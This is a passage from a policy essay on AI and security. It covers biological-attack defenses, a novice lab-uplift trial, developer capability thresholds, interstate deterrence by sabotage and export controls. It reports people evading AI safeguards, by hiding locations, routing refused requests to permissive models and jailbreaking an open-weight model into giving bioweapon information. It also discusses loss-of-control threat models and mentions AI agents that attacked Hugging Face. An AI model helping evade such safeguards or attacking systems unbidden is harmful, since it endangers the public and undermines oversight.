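The other set of data is losses by size of organization. If losses fell at large companies and rose at small ones after the release of a capable open-weight model, total losses might hardly change, and both sides of the debate could claim to be right. Insurers hold some of these figures, but many small organizations have no cyber insurance, and victims often don't disclose ransom payments. A legal duty to report attacks, along with the victim's size, the flaw involved and the date a fix became available, would produce both sets of data.

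## Biological attacks: whether defense can keep up

A software fix can be copied at almost no cost. In a pandemic, the pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. An attacker needs, in principle, only one successful release and materials that many laboratories buy routinely. The case for wide access to AI is therefore much weaker for contagious disease than for software.

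### Why vaccines come late

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that scientists can design a vaccine within 24 hours of reading a new virus's genome. The delay comes from testing, approving, manufacturing and especially distributing it. The G7 countries have aimed to have a vaccine ready within 100 days, but the omicron variant of Covid infected a quarter of the US population and perhaps half of Europe's within 100 days of being sequenced in November 2021. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt adds that a virus released in several places at once would spread even faster.

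A simple formula for early growth shows why the starting point matters:

cases = starting cases × 2^(days ÷ doubling time)

If cases double every 5 days, one case becomes about a million after 100 days. A thousand starting cases would become a billion, although the spread would slow before then as people stayed home or became immune. At this rate, responding 15 days sooner means facing an eighth as many cases. Vaccine design is already so fast that AI could save at most a day there. It would help far more if it shortened trials or manufacturing.

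The asymmetry applies only to diseases that spread from person to person. Anthrax does not, and antibiotics can treat it, so an anthrax attack has more in common with a bombing than with a pandemic. Although an attacker needs to succeed only once, that success depends on getting many earlier steps right. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that about 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published methods for assembling a virus, but wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that would credibly start a new pandemic if they assembled it.

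### The trial of novices

AI might increase the number of people who can complete those steps, but few researchers have tested this with people. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon but did no laboratory work.

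*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

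The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the internet group's to AI raising it to 2.6 times that rate, or about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore rules out a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

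Other results slightly favored the AI group. Its members succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), did so about six days sooner, and got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Using the same statistical model, they estimated that AI made finishing the whole three-task sequence only 1.32 times as likely. Multiplying the single-task gain over three tasks would give almost a threefold increase, but the estimate is lower, perhaps because people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at the others anyway.

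The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching. Some of the shortfall may have come from how people used the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyze. But those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

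The trial differs from a real attempt in ways that push in both directions. The researchers provided a stocked laboratory and simplified some tasks, while a real attacker would have to find equipment and materials and then join all the steps together. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks and would now have better models. GPT-5 came out only in the trial's last few weeks. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. (One of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which had no authority over the design.)

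### What developers have concluded about newer models

The public evidence on 2026 models is mostly companies' judgments about their own products. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model from October, the same way, having assessed it for this capability only with automated tests. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described the decision as precautionary. A company that cannot rule out a capability may prudently act as though the model has it, but doing so does not measure what novices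 can do. These findings do not contradict the trial.

Judging whether a model could help make new weapons has become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic also placed Opus 5, from July, between the two thresholds. In September it released its next model in two forms, and the public one, Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

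Anthropic also reworded the threshold that year. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old wording described helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new wording requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold seems harder to meet, so a finding of "not crossed" may be less reassuring than before. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

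### Reported misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld their names and countries, along with most details of the work.

In the first case, a platform that served dozens of life scientists hid their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic's filter blocked a request about making a virus more dangerous, and the company banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days, and later programmed the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu, but the filters confined the conversation to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks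 those models gave mostly clerical help.

The filters blocked less in the other cases. One person used Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on a family of viruses in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes, and the filters were not designed to stop that. Anthropic concludes that filters alone cannot allow beneficial research while blocking harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to approve users in advance.

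These observations cover what people tried to do and don't measure how much closer anyone came to a weapon. A 30-day search for activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that trained scientists want these models enough to evade controls, and that a ban may last only days. They reveal little about amateurs, the group the novice trial examined.

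CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could see these cases partly because Claude is a closed model. CBS also reports that the security company Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of the open-weight Kimi 2.6, which then produced dangerous information, including about biological weapons. This shows what the model will discuss once its safeguards fail, but not that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

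### Delaying an attack

Esvelt divides protection into delaying the misuse of biology, detecting outbreaks and defending people against infection. His cost estimates date from 2022.

The main physical means of delay is screening orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that screens orders compares the sequence a laboratory requests with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Esvelt thinks that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. Under Bostrom's assumptions, a hundredfold cut in the number of capable and willing attackers, from 1,000 to 10, would remove about two thirds of the risk.

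Getting every DNA supplier to screen orders is difficult. In 2022, the members of an industry group screened orders voluntarily and at considerable expense, but Esvelt noted that suppliers outside the group were easy to find. If nine out of ten suppliers screen, an attacker loses only a little time finding the tenth. The US requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. This gives those suppliers more business, but the rule does not bind private buyers. Screening against lists of known dangers may also miss new designs. But screening still works when everyone can run a capable AI model, because an attacker needs the DNA as well as the instructions.

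Esvelt also proposes a treaty to stop research that identifies viruses capable of causing pandemics. He proposes liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes as well, so that institutions doing risky research would bear more of its cost.

### Detecting an outbreak

Health agencies usually test for diseases they already know. An attacker could choose one they don't test for, or one that spreads for months before anyone looks ill, as HIV did. Esvelt proposes sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an airport, and looking for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common. Anything that causes a pandemic has to grow this way, so the method can detect diseases that agencies don't know to test for. It is less sensitive than a test for one known virus, but once it finds a threat, officials can test for it specifically to map its spread.

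Esvelt estimated that a basic global network at major air hubs would cost as little as tens of millions of dollars a year, and that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year. He expected prices to keep falling. A small version already exists, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began sampling wastewater from some arriving flights during the Covid pandemic. *Find out more*, from SecureBio, the nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, lists studies from 2024 and 2025 on where and how to sample, which are questions that designers of a full system still have to settle. A warning also protects people only if someone has prepared a response.

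### Defending people against infection

Esvelt's priority after an alarm is to keep food, water, power, policing and healthcare running. He estimates that about 10% of the US population does this work. These people would need respirators that protect them well enough that they would be willing to go to work in a pandemic that killed most of those infected. He favors a battery-powered device that blows filtered air into a mask. In his example, someone who shares a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and such a device in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six.

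The equipment exists, but Esvelt wanted a version that is comfortable, durable and safe even when the wearer adjusts it badly. At an assumed price of $300 each, devices for about 34 million Americans would cost roughly $10 billion, or about 1% of one year's US defense spending. Trying to isolate everyone would cost far more. Carl Shulman guesses that some rich countries could run their societies under the strictest laboratory containment if they had years of warning, but only by mobilizing their economies as they did in the Second World War.

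Unlike respirators, cleaner indoor air protects people who take no precautions, which matters if an outbreak seems mild at first. Aircraft replace their air more than 20 times an hour while the ventilation is running, but matching that rate in ordinary buildings would be expensive and often noisy. Far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light at wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometers, may be cheaper. The light damages viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces, but proteins in the outer layers of human skin and eyes absorb it before it reaches living cells. Esvelt wrote that overhead lamps could reduce pathogens by more than 90% in seconds and appeared to be harmless. Remaining uncertainties include long-term safety, the ozone the lamps produce, and how many infections they prevent in a busy school rather than a test chamber.

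Cleaner air would be useful even if no attack ever came. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. If better air prevented a tenth of that loss, it would save $30 billion a year.

Vaccines have received most of the money. Esvelt notes that more than two thirds of the funds requested for a US pandemic preparedness plan were for biomedicine. He supports rapid vaccine production but considers it unreliable against an attack, because a capable attacker could alter a virus to evade known vaccines, and some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine. US support has also been unsteady. In August 2025, the US health department canceled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign fastest.

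| Layer | Does it work against an unfamiliar pathogen? | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Only if it resembles a known one | Considerable for suppliers | In use, with gaps |
| Sequencing of wastewater or air | Yes, if it spreads | Under $1 billion a year for all US ports of entry | Small programs |
| Respirators for essential workers | Yes, if it spreads through the air | About $10 billion for the US at an assumed $300 each | Usable, but needs better designs |
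| Ventilation and far-UVC | Yes, if it spreads through the air | High for ventilation, uncertain for lamps | Ventilation is ready, lamps need more field tests |
| Vaccines | Each new pathogen usually needs a new one | Billions of dollars | Proven, but slow |

### Why restriction and defense fit together here

People can install germicidal lamps, wear respirators and sample wastewater without a frontier model. A government can therefore restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities and spend heavily on defense without one policy undermining the other, which is harder in cybersecurity.

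The main drawback of restricting access to AI is that it hinders medical research. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5.5 also limit biology research that could do good as well as harm, so a scientist without an approved account may lose help with a vaccine or a cancer drug. Approving laboratories in advance would reduce this problem. Biologists already work in identifiable institutions, so checking them is easier than checking everyone who maintains software.

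Timing is a bigger problem. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by only a few months, as they do on cyber tasks, restrictions on closed models will stop working before anyone can refit a country's buildings. They might work long enough to extend screening to more suppliers or expand an existing sequencing program. For slower projects, controls on DNA are more useful than controls on AI because they can still work after the models have spread. That advantage will shrink if laboratories can cheaply make DNA on their own machines, which is why Bostrom proposes leaving synthesis to a few monitored companies.

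### When defensive research reveals a danger

Scientists who look for the next pandemic virus in animals hope to prepare vaccines before it reaches people. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) argued that finding one would be a disaster for security. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody then had access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people could make such a virus once scientists had shown it to be dangerous and published its genome.

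This is a serious objection to some defensive research, and it comes from an advocate of defense. Its strength depends on whether published instructions can replace practical skill, as Esvelt thinks they increasingly do. In the novice trial, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the central tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, which suggests that instructions have not gone far in replacing skill for beginners. But the thousands of people Esvelt has in mind are trained scientists, whom the trial did not test.

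The case for such research is that natural outbreaks will keep happening, and knowing which animal viruses are close to infecting people could save lives. Governments can avoid much of the dilemma by first funding measures that don't require a list of dangerous viruses, such as respirators, whose filters work equally well whether or not anyone has identified the virus in advance.

### The quiet record of bioterrorism

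Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon, and 751 people fell ill but nobody died. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and a graduate-trained virologist, Seiichi Endo, who started its biological program in 1990, but the program caused no known deaths. The cult used nerve gas in its attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people.

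Aum's failure suggests that skill and organization were in short supply, rather than willing people. That is reassuring, but also worrying because AI might supply the skill. The best evidence so far indicates that models in mid-2025 gave beginners only a little of it.

Years without a catastrophic biological attack are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. If the chance of an attack is 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is about 82%; if it is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 98%. Twenty years without an attack are therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the lower risk, although the risks differ tenfold. Companies learn from thousands of cyberattacks every year, but a government that waits for comparable data on pandemics, or for a first incident, may learn too late to build defenses.

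Uncertainty about the risk makes it hard to justify a defense useful only against terrorists. Cleaner air and early detection are much easier to justify despite that uncertainty, because they also protect people from influenza and the next natural pandemic.

### Findings that would change the balance

Repeating the novice trial with 2026 models would be the most informative single study. Researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%. If a quarter of novices finished with AI, Anthropic's precautions would look justified and the release of comparable open weights would look reckless. If completion stayed below 10%, companies would have a good reason to loosen filters that obstruct legitimate biologists. Running the trial with trained scientists as well would test the group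 that appears in the misuse cases.

The trial should also include an open-weight model. If it helped participants as much as the best closed model did, screening and protective equipment would deserve priority over further restrictions on closed models.

Governments could test the defenses too. With permission, inspectors could place suspicious-looking orders for harmless DNA with every supplier they can find and count how many suppliers ship them. Public health agencies could measure how many infections a sequencing network misses before it raises an alarm. Schools and nursing homes could install far-UVC lamps in randomly chosen rooms and compare how often people fall ill with and without them. If the lamps cut infections as sharply in occupied rooms as in laboratories, fast-spreading viruses would infect far fewer people before vaccines were ready.

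## Between states: a lead, a balance or a shared slowdown

Respirators and germicidal lamps protect one country's people without threatening anyone else's. Military defenses can threaten other countries, because a state that can block a rival's retaliation has less reason to fear starting a war. This creates a security dilemma. When a government builds powerful AI for protection, its rivals have to guess how else it might use that AI.

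### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants safety can buy defensive weapons without alarming its neighbors, and states get a warning when a neighbor starts buying offensive ones.

| | Defense has the advantage | Attack has the advantage |
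|---|---|---|
| States can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others | Peaceful states can signal their intentions, but an aggressor may win |
| States cannot tell them apart | New weapons cause alarm, but attacking is still unattractive | Most dangerous: every purchase looks like a threat, and striking early pays |

AI for air and drone defense could belong in the safest category. If an attacking drone costs $30,000, a defender who shoots it down with a $3 million missile spends a hundred times as much as the attacker. With $3,000 interceptor drones that hit half the time, stopping it would cost about $6,000 on average. AI guidance that makes cheap interceptors more accurate therefore favors defense. Rivals can also recognize that a short-range interceptor next to a power station is defensive, because it can't reach a distant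 city. But the same guidance software can steer an attack drone into a truck, and air defenses can shield an advancing army, as Egypt's missiles did when its troops crossed the Suez Canal in 1973.

Cyber defense is much harder to recognize. In June 2026, while Anthropic was running Project Glasswing to help defenders, reports emerged that it had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A Chinese official can't tell whether a given model is being used for defense or offense. A state can show some restraint by reporting flaws to software makers, since a repaired flaw can't be used in an attack, but it can't prove it has reported them all.

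Using AI to analyze intelligence can ease or worsen tensions between rival states. A government that can read satellite images quickly and accurately is less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI might also find nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which states rely on to survive a first strike. Other governments can't see whether analysts are looking for signs of an invasion or for these weapons.

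### The lesson of missile defense

Missile defense shows how a shield can look like preparation for an attack. Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a defense that stops 90% of incoming warheads. If its rival fires all of its warheads first, 100 get through. But if the defended state strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, only 100 remain to retaliate, and ten get through. The defended state is therefore hit by a tenth as many warheads if it starts the war. To get 100 warheads through after such an attack, the rival would need to start with 10,000.

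The United States and the Soviet Union limited this danger with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed each side only two defended sites, later reduced to one. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which aimed to make nuclear missiles obsolete. His adviser Paul Nitze said that adding defenses had to be cheaper than adding the missiles to overcome them, a condition close to Jervis's measure of cost. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the program never produced an impenetrable defense despite heavy spending. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Vladimir Putin later cited that decision when he presented new weapons designed to evade American defenses.

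The effect of a defense also depends on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos preserve a state's ability to retaliate, which discourages both sides from striking first. Interceptors around cities help a state escape retaliation if it strikes first. By this reasoning, a system that reliably stopped every enemy missile would alarm other states, while using AI to repair hospital software should not, because it does little to help a government start a war.

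AI could make such changes arrive faster than armed forces can respond. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. It notes that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. It proposes preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could disarm the United States, but acknowledges that this could start a destabilizing arms race.

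### A lead held by democracies

If rivals can't be sure of each other's intentions, one response is to keep the less dangerous side ahead. In his July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei worried most about authoritarian states having better models than democracies. The strongest form of the argument is that a government with no independent courts or elections could use superior AI to make its rule permanent at home and to coerce its neighbors. A large lead would also let democracies pause at a dangerous moment without falling behind.

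To preserve a lead, Amodei supports export controls on advanced chips and action against the distillation of American models. The United States tightened its chip export controls in October 2022.

The chip controls appear to limit how much AI Chinese companies can run. Scientific American reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders estimate that China is about two years behind the United States in computing power.

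The controls have done much less to keep Chinese models inferior. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A simple estimate of the delay that a shortage of chips should cause is then

delay in months = 8 × log₂(leader's computing power ÷ follower's computing power)

A developer with an eighth of the leader's computing power would be 24 months behind. But the US government's testers put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems on cyber tasks. By this formula, a four-month lag would require about 70% of the leader's computing power, and Chinese developers almost certainly have far less. More efficient methods, smuggled chips and distillation could all help explain the difference. The formula could also be wrong to assume that both sides use the same share of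 their chips for training.

Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much distillation contributes to China's progress. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that the technology companies behind the July open letter rejected the charge that Kimi rests on stolen material. Enforcement is difficult because a request made to copy a model can look like an ordinary customer's question. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lead considerably if it explains most of China's progress, but would achieve little if Chinese researchers are simply good at working with fewer chips.

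Export controls may also have encouraged the spread of open weights. Cheung and Wang describe Beijing's support for open-weight models as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power. A company that can't serve every customer itself can still win users by letting them run the model on their own machines. The controls could therefore preserve an American advantage over China while helping powerful models reach criminals sooner.

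Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads. The evidence on models supports this conclusion better than the evidence on computing power does. A country with more chips can still run more copies of a model, and that advantage might become more valuable if AI takes over AI research. It could then produce the large lead that Amodei's argument requires, but other governments might act before that happens.

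### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues consider how China would respond to an American project to build superintelligence and gain a permanent monopoly on power. The system would endanger everyone, including China, if the Americans lost control of it, and China would be at their mercy if they kept control. China would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and the United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese one.

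They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start by spying on its rival's project and then secretly sabotage it, for example by corrupting training data or causing chips to fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data center's power and cooling systems, first with cyberattacks and eventually with missiles. Burying the data center would offer little protection, because hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. It would also make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

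Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centers, which would keep the standoff stable much as the 1972 treaty did. They also recommend giving clear warnings about what would provoke each level of response, building data centers far from cities, and using inspections to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, which might eventually let them develop stronger AI safely.

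Terrorists have no large data centers to lose, so this kind of deterrence doesn't work on them. Against them, the strategy relies on the nonproliferation measures that Toner criticized. To keep track of advanced chips, governments would license sales, send inspectors to check that the chips were where the buyer said, and require chips to detect their approximate location and stop working if smuggled. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it favored defense, but would restrict one that favored attack and could cause a catastrophe, such as AI that can engineer pathogens or attack critical infrastructure.

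The two parts of the strategy conflict over security. Nonproliferation requires developers to protect their weights, but the deterrent requires rival governments to be able to spy on those developers. Security that stops criminals but not major intelligence services would serve both aims, though it would be hard to calibrate and few companies would choose it.

Critics, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND in a 2025 commentary, have also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if it suffers an unmistakable attack. MAIM requires a state to attack first, because of what a rival's project might become. Some governments may doubt that anyone would risk a war between nuclear powers over a training run, and test the threat.

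Jason Ross Arnold raised another objection in 2025, that governments can't observe each other's progress well enough. Suppose one of 20 large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognize such a bid 90% of the time but wrongly suspect an ordinary project 10% of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 ordinary ones. If every flagged project is attacked, about two thirds of the attacks will hit the wrong target. Inspections would reduce these errors, but they require cooperation, which the standoff is supposed to make unnecessary at first.

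Secrecy also weakens the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer who blames a failed run on a software fault will try again. Generous and colleagues worry that identifying an attacker with confidence could also become impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore gives good reasons to expect a bid for monopoly to provoke sabotage, but weaker reasons to expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

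### States without a frontier model

Most countries have no frontier AI developer and depend on the two that do. *Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, says the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. All fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

The American export order of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, showed allied governments the risk of this dependence. Users lost access without notice and usually had no remedy under their contracts. Those who had bought access through a large cloud platform lost it too, because the order applied to the developer. On June 26, officials exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos, the more specialized model, and foreign users got Fable back on July 1, after 19 days. France's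 president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

Competitors saw an opportunity in the order. The next day, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders, Lawfare reports. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) lists erratic US export controls among the obstacles to Washington's plan to sell American AI abroad.

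Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could never fully trust American assurances. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about five megawatts. The cost of a leading training run has also grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, so a country that caught up would have to keep spending more to stay level.

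Running an existing model is far cheaper. A government can operate its own computers and use open-weight models for its most sensitive work for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Singapore's national AI program builds on the Chinese model Qwen, and warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically replaces one dependence with another.

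That dependence differs from reliance on an American service, because nobody can take back weights that a government has already downloaded. The risk comes from later purchases and updates. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidized equipment that helped Chinese telecom companies enter developing countries. The model is free, but the customer may buy Chinese chips, cloud services and support to run it. Users also depend on Chinese companies for the next version, which Beijing may withhold.

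On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover certain models with at least two trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3, and others that rank among the world's top ten, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations and says the consultation was to run until November 15. Use of Chinese models over the internet would stay unrestricted, the reverse of the American order in June. The commerce ministry gave the familiar reason that malicious groups might use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

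The draft would not necessarily end open releases. It excludes open-source technology already in the public domain and promises automatic licenses for some exports. But one part took effect immediately. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies with the government, a step without precedent in earlier revisions of the list. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS 2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers the consequences for other countries and calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is leaving the supply open for now while making clear that it could close it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) notes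 that observers have predicted a crackdown since January 2025 yet the releases have continued, which is a reason for caution about either reading.

Woodward and Rogoyski's advice would work under either government's restrictions. They recommend that a country use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep a copy of an open-weight model with enough computers to run it, and practice switching over before it has to. Governments should also negotiate guarantees of notice and continued access, as they do for energy. They think basic security, such as installing updates and managing passwords, would almost certainly protect a country with little money more than training a model would.

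The Centre for Future Generations proposes a similar combination for Europe, which has only 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments would invest in resilience against models they don't control and direct some of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing toward European open-weight developers. The Centre warns against buying European models where they are clearly worse, since that would harm public services and discredit the policy.

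Jackson argues that a country that manages AI's risks well might overtake one that gets the technology first. Suppose the leader gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $40 billion a year to accidents and attacks. A follower starts two years later with the same gains but loses only $20 billion a year. The follower catches up in total net benefit eight years after the leader started, and then moves ahead. This result depends on the follower getting the technology, and on the leader not using its two-year lead to gain a decisive military advantage.

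### Slowing development for everyone

Neither a lead nor a deterrent protects anyone if people lose control of the AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think a full-speed attempt with today's safeguards would probably end in a loss of control. Generous and colleagues add that a rogue AI might have motives that make it impossible to deter. Resilience would help against some of its attacks, but defenders can't prepare for methods that only a superhuman system would discover. People who accept this argument conclude that every country has to slow down.

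The argument depends on how close such systems are, and on whether they would be so hard to control. Some leading companies now take the argument seriously. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic wanted companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown.

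The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" turned this into a wider campaign, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the letter rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and having the option to slow it down is a good way to reduce the danger. Someone could accept the first two claims but reject the third, for example because they expect only the more cautious companies to comply. Supporters say they want to prevent a sudden acceleration rather than halt AI development, and most would still let AI advance very quickly.

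Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed independent evaluators working inside companies, coordination among companies on the speed of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, who can reveal how fast a company is moving but don't slow it down. The call for global cooperation is also in some tension with Amodei's support for chip controls. A lead would give the United States room to slow down, but China has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it behind.

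The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would go much further. Its draft international agreement, published in November 2025, would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need monitoring, as would any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The agreement would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence.

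Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of cheating. MIRI responds by making verification central to its agreement. It wants to restrict research as well as chips, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a model needs. If they keep halving that requirement every eight months, a model that takes ten times the permitted amount today will fit under the limit in about 27 months. The research restrictions would be the easiest part of the agreement for a government to violate in secret, because new ideas are harder for inspectors to find than large data centers.

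The United States and China are still far from such an agreement. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Reuters reported. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Even a simple incident channel could be valuable, because if AI agents attacked Chinese companies as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

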